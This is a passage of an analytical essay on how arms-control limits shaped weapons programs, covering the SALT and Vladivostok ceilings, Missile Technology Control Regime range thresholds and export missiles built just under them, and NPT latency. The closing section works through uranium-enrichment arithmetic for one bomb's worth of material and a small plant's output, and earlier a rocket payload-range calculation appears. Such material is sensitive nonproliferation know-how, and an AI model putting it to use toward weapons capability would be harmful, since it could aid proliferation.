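The briefing notes tell officials to compare the agreement with having none, "not with an ideal agreement." By that standard, the strongest argument for it is the Soviet building program. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet land-based missile force grew from roughly 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks, with some 200 more added each year. The United States had added none since 1967.

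If the Soviet Union had kept up that pace for the agreement's five years, it would have added another 1,000 launchers, for a total of about 2,600. It could also have fitted many of them with MIRVs. At three warheads each, a modest number for a Soviet missile, the extra launchers would have carried 3,000 warheads. By this reckoning, the launcher freeze also restrained warheads, though its terms did not mention them.

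The case for the agreement is weaker at sea. American officials expected that without a limit the Soviet Union would have 80 to 85 modern submarines within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. The agreement allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. That was at least 18 fewer submarines than forecast, but perhaps only a little over 50 fewer missiles, not counting the old launchers that Moscow had to retire.

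All of these savings depend on the assumption that the Soviet Union would otherwise have kept building at the same rate. The notes include the caveat, "Perhaps the Soviets did not intend to go above present numbers". That possibility has some support, because the United States had stopped at 1,054 land-based launchers without any agreement and turned to MIRVs instead. Soviet planners might have done the same once their own MIRVs were ready. The CIA had seen the first signs of a Soviet MIRV program by June 1969, so the program did not begin as a way around the 1972 freeze.

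The timing also weakens Kieninger's claim that SALT I "spurred the arms race". The American MIRV program was seven years old when Nixon signed, and deployment was under way, so for American warheads the agreement mostly reflected a decision already made. It is easier to argue that the freeze led the Soviets to put more warheads in existing silos instead of building new ones, but this holds only if they would otherwise have kept building.

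The agreement looks much worse when compared with a MIRV ban, though Kieninger accepts that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to Smith's freeze. In the State Department's minutes for 17 July 1969, Smith mentions hearing that low-level Soviet officials had said a ban on MIRV tests could come quickly, but he dismisses this as probably "irresponsible chit-chat". The best chance of a deal was in the year after that meeting, before the United States finished testing, but Nixon never let his negotiators find out whether the Soviet Union would agree.

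## The Vladivostok and SALT II ceilings

On 23 and 24 November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a successor to the 1972 agreement. It would run from October 1977 to the end of 1985. Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, a total that now included heavy bombers as well as long-range missiles. Up to 1,320 of them could be missiles with MIRVs. The outline did not limit the total number of warheads or throw weight, the payload a missile can lift.

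| | United States | Soviet Union | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and heavy bombers, late 1974 | About 2,300 | About 2,500 | 2,400 |
| MIRVed missiles, late 1974 | Under about 1,000 | None or very few | 1,320 |
| MIRVed missiles planned for 1983 | 1,450 | – | 1,320 |

The totals and the American plan come from *SALT Fact Sheet* (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974). The two MIRV counts for 1974 are based on *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control* (1977) by Herbert Scoville, a former CIA and arms control official. He wrote that the United States had about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by early 1977 and that the Soviet Union had deployed none when the two leaders met. Kieninger dates the first Soviet deployments to 1974, but either way the Soviet Union could still deploy nearly all of the 1,320 that the ceiling allowed.

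The overall ceiling was close to what each side had. The Soviet Union would have to give up about 100 missiles or bombers, and the United States could add about 100.

The MIRV ceiling was 9 percent below the American plan of 1,450 missiles, but that plan included 154 of the MX, a large land-based missile still in development. Without the MX, the plan came to 1,296 missiles, just inside the limit. In *The Vladivostok Agreement* (1974), a paper the administration sent to Congress and newspaper editors, Kissinger acknowledged that "we geared the MIRV limit to a minimum program" that the United States already wanted.

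### Equality at the higher figure

The demand for equal numbers came from the Senate. Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who favored large defense budgets, objected that the 1972 agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers. In speeches that summer, reproduced by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), he insisted that the next agreement must not leave the United States with inferior levels. The Senate adopted his amendment in September 1972 by 56 votes to 35.

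Jackson's amendment required equality but did not set the common number. That autumn, according to the OSD Historical Office, Kissinger's interagency committee considered three possibilities, using 2,200 as the American level and 2,500 as the Soviet one.

| Equal ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Scraps 700 | Scraps 1,000 |
| 2,200 | Stays the same | Scraps 300 |
| 2,500 | Can add 300 | Stays the same |

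An equal ceiling set above the smaller force leaves that side room to build. Kissinger thought 2,500 would be the easiest number to negotiate because neither side would have to scrap anything, but he was unsure whether Congress would pay to reach it. He doubted that Moscow would accept 2,200, since only the Soviet Union would have to make cuts. The Joint Chiefs cared more about equality than about the number. Their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote in May 1973 that equal totals "even at the 2500 level" were better than an agreement that gave the Soviet Union more launchers.

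In October 1974, Brezhnev offered a ceiling of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, with the difference compensating for British and French missile submarines. Kissinger told Ford that planned American forces came to only 1,976 launchers. Reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying more new ones, and he considered both expensive and unnecessary. He saw no meaningful strategic advantage in the extra 200 Soviet launchers, but he expected a bad political reaction to unequal numbers and advised Ford to insist on equality.

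The United States had recently proposed a limit of 2,200 launchers for each side. The Vladivostok agreement allowed it 2,400, which was 424 more than the modern force it planned. Nobody in Washington had identified a military need for the extra 424.

The equal MIRV limit agreed at Vladivostok raised the Soviet allowance much more than the American one. In June 1974, Nixon had offered a limit of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union. Moscow refused, and five months later the two sides agreed on 1,320 each. That was nearly double the Soviet allowance in Nixon's offer and a fifth more than the American one, though the comparison isn't exact because his offer would have run only until 1979.

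### The argument for building up to the limit

On the morning of 2 December, Ford told his advisers that "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". The minutes of the National Security Council (1974) record Kissinger's reply that if Congress refused, it would be buying "perceived inferiority". Kissinger later added that the levels "permit us to go up". He also wanted to defend the budget for the sake of the negotiations, warning that the Soviets could hold up the final treaty if they concluded that the United States had no chance of meeting its levels.

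Ford made the same argument in public that evening. A reporter noted that the United States had not quite reached the ceiling and asked whether he meant to stay below it or try to reach it. Ford answered that he would stay below it, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling", and that his budget would aim at that. In the same transcript (Department of State, 1974), he also accepted $18 billion a year as a rough cost for strategic forces and said he expected the spending to continue until the two countries negotiated lower limits.

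Ford treated the Vladivostok ceiling as a minimum, much as Congress had treated the naval treaty limits in 1934. The agreement did not oblige the United States to build up to the ceiling, and the White House's own fact sheet stated that it "requires no additional programs". Ford's interpretation is unusually clear evidence that the ceiling was used to legitimize a buildup.

It is harder to show that the ceiling changed what the United States built. The best evidence is a briefing that Kissinger's staff prepared for Ford before the summit, attached to the *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State (Sonnenfeldt) to Secretary*. It recommended seeking equality from 1984, which would let the United States reach 2,400 "by extending Trident and B–1 production". It also recommended a limit of 288 Trident missiles instead of the planned 240, so that American forces could reach the total.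 Officials were choosing weapons to fill a ceiling. The briefing listed a further advantage, which was that production would still be running when the agreement expired.

The United States did not carry out those plans. Carter canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and the American force never grew to 2,400. Kissinger may not have minded much. He had told the December meeting that it made no difference whether the ceiling was 2,400 or 2,200, because both sides had more than enough weapons at any level. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, advised against saying so in public while the administration was trying to get the defense budget passed.

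### Critics and the administration's reply

At the press conference, Helen Thomas of United Press International told Ford that the pact "permits the nuclear buildup to go ahead". Another reporter asked how the pact could be a cap when larger missiles could carry more and more warheads. Ford answered that the United States was also free to build larger missiles, and called this flexibility one of the agreement's benefits.

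Jackson thought the ceilings were too high and wanted Congress to send the agreement back for renegotiation, the Press reported that December. He had insisted on equality in 1972, but his objection was consistent with his position in early 1974, when he was also urging equality at lower levels, as Nixon acknowledged in *Letter From President Nixon to Senator Henry Jackson*. Ford told the National Security Council that he would have liked 1,700 or 2,000 himself, "but these were negotiations".

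Arms controllers objected mainly to the MIRV limit. Scoville wrote that it "only served as an authorization" for the Soviet Union to continue its program. He blamed the American policy of building MIRVs as bargaining chips, which he argued had led the United States to endorse a Soviet buildup that threatened American missiles. In *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I*, the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty (1975) observed that both sides could deploy most of what they planned and would feel the limits only once they reached them. But he credited the agreement with settling old disputes, such as whether to count British and French submarines. The trade magazine Aviation Week (1974), which did not oppose new weapons, agreed that both countries could do "pretty much what they already contemplated".

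The administration replied that its critics were using the wrong baseline. Ford said the deal "puts a cap on future buildups", and that without it the Soviet Union would have gone well beyond both limits and forced the United States to follow. Intelligence estimates supported him, since even the lowest projection of Soviet forces was above the agreed limits. But William Colby, the director of central intelligence, cautioned that many of the estimates were matters of judgment and "might be open to attack".

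Kissinger projected that in 1985 the Soviet Union would have 8,000 to 9,000 warheads under the agreement, and the United States about 11,000. Without an agreement, the Soviet total could be anywhere from 11,000 to 20,000. By these figures, the agreement would prevent between 2,000 and 12,000 Soviet warheads, a range too wide to show much about the ceiling's value. Even under the agreement, he expected the Soviet arsenal to more than double from the 3,700 warheads Haig had counted in 1972.

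He also argued that lower limits would have required more American weapons first. In his view, the Soviet Union would accept a smaller number only if it faced a large American program, so Congress should approve up to $10 billion for a buildup if it wanted to renegotiate. His critics could reply that the United States had tried this with MIRVs and ended up facing more Soviet MIRVs.

The 1,320 ceiling probably both permitted a Soviet buildup and limited it. Kissinger said that American officials regarded 1,000 MIRVed missiles in five years as the minimum Soviet program. At that pace the Soviet Union would have had 2,000 after ten years, so the ceiling could restrain only the later part of the buildup.

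### The treaty of 1979

Ford hoped to sign a treaty in 1975, but the talks stalled over two weapons that Vladivostok had not settled. One was the cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that flies under radar, in which the United States had a long lead. The other was the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could reach the United States under some conditions. Carter proposed much lower ceilings in 1977, but the high numbers were difficult to negotiate down once both sides had accepted them. Brezhnev refused to discard the Vladivostok package, according to a Department of State documentary history.

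Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, keeps the ceiling of 2,400 until 1 January 1981, then lowers it to 2,250. (The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mistakenly dates this cut to 1985.) Within that total, the treaty sets three lower limits. The table compares them with the forces the two sides declared at the signing, as published by the Federation of American Scientists.

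| What the limit counts | Limit | US forces | US room | Soviet forces | Soviet room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,250 | 2,283 | –33 | 2,504 | –254 |
| MIRVed missiles plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 271 | 752 | 568 |
| MIRVed missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 | 1,046 | 154 | 752 | 448 |
| MIRVed missiles on land | 820 | 550 | 270 | 608 | 212 |

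The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about a tenth of its launchers and bombers. The United States would have had to cut 33, and could have done so with little loss because the 573 bombers on its list included more than 200 old B-52s in storage.

Both sides could still add many warheads. The treaty banned additional fixed launchers on land, so a new land-based MIRVed missile would usually replace an older one. If the Soviet Union had put six warheads instead of one on each of the 448 launchers it had room for, it would have added 2,240 warheads. If it had also scrapped 254 single-warhead missiles to meet the overall limit, it would have ended with 254 fewer launchers and almost 2,000 more warheads.

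The United States could expand its arsenal within the limits partly by arming bombers with long-range cruise missiles. A country with the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles allowed could still have 120 such bombers. Each B-52 could carry up to 20 cruise missiles, and new types of bomber an average of 28, according to a summary in Papers Past's *The numbers game of nuclear overkill*. A fleet of 120 B-52s could therefore carry up to 2,400 cruise missiles.

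SALT II did narrow one gap that reporters had raised with Ford, by limiting the number of warheads on each missile. Existing types could carry no more warheads than the largest number already flight-tested on that type. A new land-based type could carry no more than ten, and a submarine missile no more than fourteen. The Soviet Union's largest missiles could have lifted more than ten, so the limit prevented an increase in warheads that the launcher ceilings would have allowed.

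### Room for the MX

Each side could also test and deploy one new type of "light" land-based missile. The treaty defined a light missile as one no larger than the SS-19, the largest Soviet missile in that class, which was much bigger than the American Minuteman. The United States used its allowance for the MX. Carter approved its full-scale development in June 1979, days before he signed the treaty. The MX carried ten warheads, the maximum for a new type, and was about as large as a light missile could be.

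The missile predated the clause, although it looks as if it was designed to fit the limit. The Pentagon's five-year plan already included 154 of them in 1974. In a fact sheet that December, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt noted that existing Minuteman silos could hold a new missile with three times the throw weight. The treaty may have fixed the missile's final size and number of warheads, but it mainly preserved room for a weapon the United States had been planning for years.

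The MX also helped Carter answer senators who thought the treaty favored the Soviet Union. He planned to build 200, which would carry 2,000 warheads. Reagan put 50 into Minuteman silos, starting in 1986. Each carried ten warheads and replaced a missile that carried three, so the 50 added 350 warheads without adding any launchers.

The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its one new type. When it also deployed the mobile SS-25, it said the missile was only a modernized version of the old SS-13. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a second new type and a violation.

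### The limits without a treaty

The Senate never voted on SALT II. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked it to put the treaty aside. Carter and then Reagan agreed to observe the terms as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The cut to 2,250 depended on the treaty entering into force, so the Soviet Union never had to make it in full.

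Both countries built close to their limits on MIRVed missiles. By the mid-1980s the Soviet Union had 818 on land, two below the limit for land-based missiles. The United States reached the combined limit of 1,200 on land and at sea by deploying new Trident submarines, and in 1985 Reagan had an older submarine dismantled so that another Trident could go to sea without exceeding it. The combined limit had been far above American forces in 1974, but by 1985 the navy had to retire weapons it could still have used.

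In May 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. The country exceeded one of them on 28 November, when the air force put into service its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles. That took the combined total of such bombers and MIRVed missiles to 1,321. In June 1979 the United States had declared only three of these bombers.

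Warhead totals are approximate because they depend on how many weapons one assigns to each bomber. Public estimates give the United States roughly 9,000 strategic warheads in 1979 and the Soviet Union roughly 5,000. By 1986 each side had about 10,000 or more. Kissinger's 1974 projection was close, though somewhat low for the Soviet Union. American officials had expected most of this growth when they agreed to the ceilings.

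## Missiles built to fall under the export threshold

While the superpowers were limiting their own long-range missiles, other countries were acquiring shorter-range ones. In April 1987 Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States adopted common rules for exporting them, called the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) describes the regime as a voluntary association whose members apply one set of guidelines to their own exports. The regime does not limit what a country may own. It now has 35 members, including Russia since 1995 and India since 2016.

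The MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer* leave every decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. No member can veto another's sale, and the regime has no penalties, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* (2021). However, American law requires sanctions for some transfers, even by countries outside the regime.

The strictest rules apply to Category I, which covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft able to carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers, as well as major parts such as rocket stages and guidance sets. Governments are to approve these exports only rarely, under a "strong presumption to deny", and are not to export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive items, many with civilian uses, which governments review case by case.

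Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explains both numbers in *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense*. A relatively unsophisticated nuclear weapon weighs about 500 kilograms, and 300 kilometers was the strategic distance in the most compact regions where the negotiators thought nuclear war likely.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several of its missiles. Such warheads can weigh much less than a crude nuclear bomb, so the members changed the rules in 1992–93. The US Government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993) apply the presumption of denial to any missile, listed or not, if the exporter believes the buyer intends it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The members also added Item 19 to Category II, which covers complete missiles with a range of at least 300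 kilometers, whatever their payload.

| Range | Payload | Treatment of a complete ballistic missile |
|---|---|---|
| 300 km or more | 500 kg or more | Strong presumption to deny |
| 300 km or more | Under 500 kg | Case-by-case review |
| Under 300 km | Any | Not listed |
| Any | Any, if intended for weapons of mass destruction | Strong presumption to deny |

The last row requires judging the buyer's intentions, which the Arms Control Association calls more difficult and subjective than judging a missile's capability. The easiest way to keep a conventional missile off the list is to limit its range to under 300 kilometers.

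### Trading payload for range

A rocket with a lighter warhead reaches a higher speed and flies farther. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Iskander short-range ballistic missile*, Russia's export model, the Iskander-E, weighs 3,800 kilograms at launch and carries a 480-kilogram warhead up to 280 kilometers. These figures allow a rough calculation of its range with a lighter warhead.

Without air resistance or gravity losses, a rocket's final speed is *v = u* ln(*M/m*), where *u* is its exhaust speed, *M* its mass at launch and *m* its mass once the fuel is gone. Over short distances, its maximum range is about *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A range of 280 kilometers requires a speed of about 1,660 meters per second. If the exhaust leaves at 2,400 meters per second, a plausible figure for solid fuel, the missile must burn about 1,900 kilograms of fuel. In the table,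 only the warhead changes; the fuel and structure stay fixed.

| Warhead | Calculated range |
|---|---|
| 500 kg | 276 km |
| 480 kg | 280 km |
| 390 kg | 300 km |
| 240 kg | 339 km |

By this calculation, such a missile would need only about 6 percent more fuel to reach the threshold of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, if its structure could hold the extra fuel without added weight. The real figures will differ.

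Under MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), as in the 1994 version, governments reviewing an export are to "take account of the ability to trade off" range and payload. The Annex defines range as the greatest distance the design allows with full tanks on the best trajectory, regardless of operational restrictions. On that definition, which the seller's own government applies, the missile in the table arguably belongs under Item 19 even if its brochure lists a range of 280 kilometers. Its export would then require a case-by-case review, but with no presumption of denial.

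The United States and China argued over the same point in the case of the Chinese M-11 missile. In August 1993 Washington imposed sanctions on Chinese and Pakistani organizations for trading in M-11 technology. The State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994) records the settlement, in which China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. A missile counted if it had enough energy to do this, regardless of its advertised or demonstrated performance. A seller therefore could not exempt a missile that flew only 280 kilometers with a heavy warhead if it could fly well over 300 with a 500-kilogram one. The promise was stricter than the guidelines, which only set a presumption that such exports would be denied.

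### Export models and export labels

The Arms Control Association has published an inventory of the world's ballistic missiles. Six of them have listed ranges just below 300 kilometers.

| Missile | Country | Listed range |
|---|---|---|
| Iskander-E | Russia | 280 km |
| DF-11 (the M-11) | China | 280 km |
| LORA | Israel | 280 km |
| Bora-1 | Turkey | 280 km |
| Hrim-2 (in development) | Ukraine | 280 km |
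| Ghaznavi | Pakistan | 290 km |

Most of the missiles listed at exactly 300 kilometers are Soviet Scud-Bs and their variants, a design older than the regime. No listed missile has a maximum range between 301 and 349 kilometers. This pattern suggests that missiles were designed to the limit, but the six ranges were not all chosen independently. Pakistan received M-11 technology from China, so the Ghaznavi's range may come from that missile. The ranges are also public estimates, and some may repeat what the makers declared.

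A seller can get under the threshold by building a less capable missile or by declaring a lower range for the same one. The Iskander-E, the export version, was clearly designed around the rules, because it is 20 kilometers and 20 kilograms below the two limits. The Russian army's Iskander-M flies 400 kilometers according to RussianSpaceWeb and up to 500 according to the Arms Control Association's inventory. The published specifications do not establish whether the export missile holds less fuel or only has different software. Russia has also supplied the longer-range version abroad. The inventory lists Armenia with the Iskander-E but Belarus, a closer ally, with a 400-kilometer Iskander-M.

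India and Russia jointly developed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile whose official range was 290 kilometers for years. Its warhead weighs about 300 kilograms, according to *Extended Range BrahMos Cruise Missile Test Launched* (2017), from the Washington research institute CSIS. The light warhead helped keep it out of Category I, and the declared range kept it out of Item 19.

India joined the regime in June 2016 and tested a longer-range BrahMos on 11 March 2017. Livefist's *‘True’ BrahMos Unleashed Today, Next 900-km Weapon* put the range at 450 kilometers and quoted the chief executive of the manufacturer, BrahMos Aerospace, as saying that existing units would soon be converted. The company said that membership had "removed caps on range".

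Accounts differ on how much the missile had to change. Naval News' *Indian Navy Tests BrahMos Missile With 'Enhanced Range' of 900 km* mentions new software and smaller parts in the propulsion system. An Indian defense ministry official, in a press report reposted on the forum thread *BrahMos Cruise Missile*, said the changes "were always doable but we held ourselves back". Geopolitics' *Brahmos Displays Its 450-Km Reach* (2017) says India had downplayed the true range for nearly two decades. The speed of the change and the plan to convert existing units suggest that the original design could fly farther than the stated 290 kilometers. If so, the missile may have belonged in Item 19 all along under the annex's definition of range.

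India's entry into the regime affected BrahMos less directly than these reports suggest. Joining probably made it politically easier for Russia to help with a longer-range missile, but the rules were the same before and after. The guidelines restricted what Russia could supply, not what India built for itself, and India had already tested the Agni-V ballistic missile, which has a range of more than 5,000 kilometers. South Asian Voices writes that the regime prohibited the export to India of missiles that could fly more than 300 kilometers, but the guidelines require only a case-by-case review if the payload is light. The guidelines also apply to transfers to "any destination", with no exemption for members.

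South Asian Voices also reported that India planned to sell the 290-kilometer version of the BrahMos in at least 15 markets. Rana's *After Philippines & Vietnam, BrahMos export queue swells* (2026) reports that the missile had no foreign buyer until 2022 and that Russia has a say in every sale. By November 2026, India had supplied it to the Philippines and reached an agreement with Vietnam, according to Hindustan Times' *BrahMos supplied to Philippines, agreement with Vietnam; other SE Asian nations keen* (2026). India's defense secretary expects exports to pass $600 million, according to Senjo's *BrahMos exports to cross $600 mn* (2026).

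### Range limits on South Korea and Iraq

South Korea and Iraq, unlike India, accepted limits on their own missiles. In 1979 South Korea agreed with the United States to develop only missiles with ranges below 180 kilometers. In 2001 the United States allowed ranges up to 300 kilometers so that South Korea could join the Missile Technology Control Regime, which turned the export threshold into a ceiling on South Korea's own forces. A third agreement in October 2012 allowed 800 kilometers with a 500-kilogram payload, enough to reach all of North Korea. South Korea and the United States ended the limits in May 2021.

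South Korea's missiles followed these limits closely. The Arms Control Association lists the Hyonmu-1's range as 180 kilometers and the later Hyunmoo-2C's as 800. South Korea tested a 500-kilometer missile in June 2015, less than three years after the limit rose. South Korea wanted longer-range missiles and could build them, but the ceilings seem to have restrained it for as long as its ally wanted them to.

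As part of the settlement after the Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 of 1991 banned Iraq from having ballistic missiles with ranges above 150 kilometers but let it keep and develop shorter-range ones. This gave Iraqi engineers a lawful reason to continue working on engines, guidance and flight tests. They produced the Al Samoud II, which the Arms Control Association lists with a range of 180 to 200 kilometers.

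In 2003 the UN inspectors ruled that Iraq's Al Samoud II missile broke the limit, and its destruction began on 1 March. About two-thirds of the declared missiles had been destroyed when the inspectors left Iraq. The export regime, by contrast, has no inspectors, so a buyer that modifies a 280-kilometer missile may never have to show anyone the result.

### Large drones and a new reading of the rules

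The guidelines have covered unmanned but not manned aircraft since 1987. Large armed drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper therefore fell into Category I, while a fighter that could carry more weapons farther did not. The United States wanted to sell these drones, but the members can change the list only by consensus.

The United States proposed changes to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* says some observers wanted to keep standards that were "widely regarded as effective". In July 2020, the United States acted alone and began treating some Category I drones with top speeds below 800 kilometers per hour as Category II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) says the purpose was partly to increase sales. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*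 (2020), by Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for nonproliferation, presents the change as a responsible way to apply the presumption of denial.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighters. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9s, according to *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025). An American official said the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The State Department maintained that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was still an important part of American security policy.

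Civilian drones come under separate Commerce Department rules, which the government also relaxed in 2026. An interim rule in January eased controls on several groups of drones, including some with a range of 300 kilometers and light payloads (Barker, *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements for Certain Civil UAV Exports*, 2026). The final rule of 13 August raised the flight time that triggers national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. According to DLA Piper's *Two US drone actions reshape export controls and import tariffs* (2026), the department reasoned that the technology was already widespread, so the old controls mainly burdened American companies. But the rule kept missile-technology controls on long-endurance drones that can fly at least 300 kilometers, regardless of payload.

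Russia and India had kept the advertised performance of their missiles below the threshold. The United States left the Reaper as it was and changed how it applied the threshold. Because each member makes its own decisions, the other members could object to the change but not stop it.

### Canceled programs and accepted sales

Supporters of the regime can point to many canceled programs. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile project in 1990, and Taiwan gave up a satellite launcher with military potential the same year. Brazil ended two missile programs in the early 1990s, and South Africa followed in 1994. Several Eastern European countries destroyed their missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining the regime.

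Spector, who compiled most of this list, acknowledges that outside events such as changes of government, the Soviet collapse and the Gulf War helped in virtually every case. He argues that the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when such events created openings. That is plausible, but the role of outside events makes the regime's own contribution hard to measure. Two items on his list are also weaker than they look. He counts China's decision in 1992 not to send M-11s to Pakistan, but the next year the United States imposed sanctions over M-11 technology. He also counts the 2001 agreement with South Korea, which raised that country's limit from 180 kilometers to 300.

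The regime failed to stop the most determined countries. India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built missiles with ranges over 1,000 kilometers, often with foreign help. The regime probably slowed some of them, since Spector lists India's long-range rockets in the 1990s among the programs it impeded.

There is also evidence that the threshold came to define which missiles were acceptable. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and defined these as missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*. In 2003 Libya pledged to eliminate its Category I missiles but kept a program for missiles below the threshold. Both governments used the threshold to separate what they gave up from what they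 kept, which legitimized the missiles below it, though less explicitly than President Ford's use of the Vladivostok ceiling did.

The claim that the regime created the trade in missiles under 300 kilometers is much harder to support. Scuds had already spread to many countries, and Saudi Arabia acquired Chinese missiles with a range of 2,600 kilometers. Without a threshold, Russia might well have offered the Iskander-M to more customers. The treaty cruisers of the 1920s grew until they reached their limit, but the Iskander-E has a shorter range than the version Russia builds for itself. AI chips made for export are similarly slower than those sold at home. The regime's most likely effect on Russian sales was to reduce the missile's range by at least 120 kilometers.

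How much the 300-kilometer export threshold limits a buyer depends on geography. A country whose targets are 400 kilometers away cannot hit them with a missile built to stay under the threshold. But in the compact regions that Speier and his colleagues had in mind when they chose 300 kilometers, a missile with a 280-kilometer range can reach nearly everything the rule was meant to protect.

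## Nuclear options left open by the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because each had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire any. The treaty has no threshold like the missile regime's payload limit, which was chosen to match a crude nuclear bomb.

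The ceiling for those other members is zero, but it covers only weapons and the work that counts as making them. A country can obey the treaty and have most of the plants, materials and skills that a bomb program would need. Nuclear latency is the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build one fairly quickly, and hedging means deliberately keeping that ability as insurance.

### Where "manufacture" begins

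Article II forbids members without nuclear weapons from manufacturing or otherwise acquiring them, or seeking help to manufacture them. Article III requires these countries to accept inspections (safeguards) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The article also obliges members to help one another do so, as the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* points out. The right holds only for activities that conform with Article II, so its extent depends on how early in a bomb program "manufacture" begins.

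The treaty does not define "manufacture". According to Arms Control Wonk (2008), a long argument during the negotiations ended in a test based on purpose. The test is named after William Foster of the US arms control agency, who explained it to the Senate in 1968. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2009) has an appendix on his remarks.

| Activity | Foster's interpretation |
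|---|---|
| Enriching uranium under inspection | Permitted |
| Stockpiling bomb-usable material for a peaceful program, under inspection | Permitted |
| Developing plutonium-fueled reactors under inspection, including research on plutonium metal | Permitted |
| Making parts that are useful only in a nuclear explosive | Banned |
| Building a prototype explosive | Banned |
| Any activity, if the facts indicate that its purpose is a bomb | Probably banned |

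The last row is the most disputed. A 2005 American compliance report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Dumbing-Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*, relied on Foster to argue that the ban "reaches more than simply the final assembly of such a device". By this reasoning, even building an enrichment plant could violate Article II if the plant was meant for weapons. The legal scholar Daniel Joyner reads "manufacture" more narrowly, as the physical making of a device or its parts. His reading could allow computer designs for a warhead, which Foster's test would prohibit.

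Joyner's reading is easier to apply, but it would let a country do nearly everything short of starting to fabricate a weapon. Foster's reading covers more, but it depends on a government's purpose, which is far harder for inspectors to establish than an amount of uranium. It also fits hedging badly, because a hedging government may truthfully say that it has not decided to build a bomb.

Article IV is just as unclear about the two technologies that matter most. Enrichment raises the share of the useful isotope in uranium, and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. The law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It* argues that negotiators accepted vague wording so that both camps could claim victory. Countries without weapons could maintain that the right includes both technologies, while the nuclear powers could deny it.

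### How much of the work comes before weapons grade

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 4 percent, and some research reactors use just under 20 percent. Bomb designers prefer about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce all of these, so it matters how much of the enrichment work is needed to reach each level.

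Engineers measure the effort in separative work. It rests on a value function,

*V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)),

where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235. The value is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a richer product and a poorer waste stream, and the separative work is the value it adds:

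*S* = *P V*(*p*) + *W V*(*w*) − *F V*(*f*).

Here *P*, *W* and *F* are the masses of product, waste and feed, and the lowercase letters are their uranium-235 fractions. If the masses are in kilograms, the result is in separative work units (SWU).

Suppose the plant always leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in its waste. One kilogram of 90 percent uranium then requires about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217 kilograms of waste. The three terms are 1.8, 1,253.8 and 1,062.6, so the work is about 193 SWU. A plant that stopped at 4 percent would hold 24.2 kilograms of reactor-grade uranium and would have done 128 SWU of work, which is 66 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

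The next table repeats the calculation for one bomb, using the IAEA's rule of thumb that a first weapon might need 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. The last column assumes a small plant that performs 5,000 SWU a year.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of work done | Work left (SWU) | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
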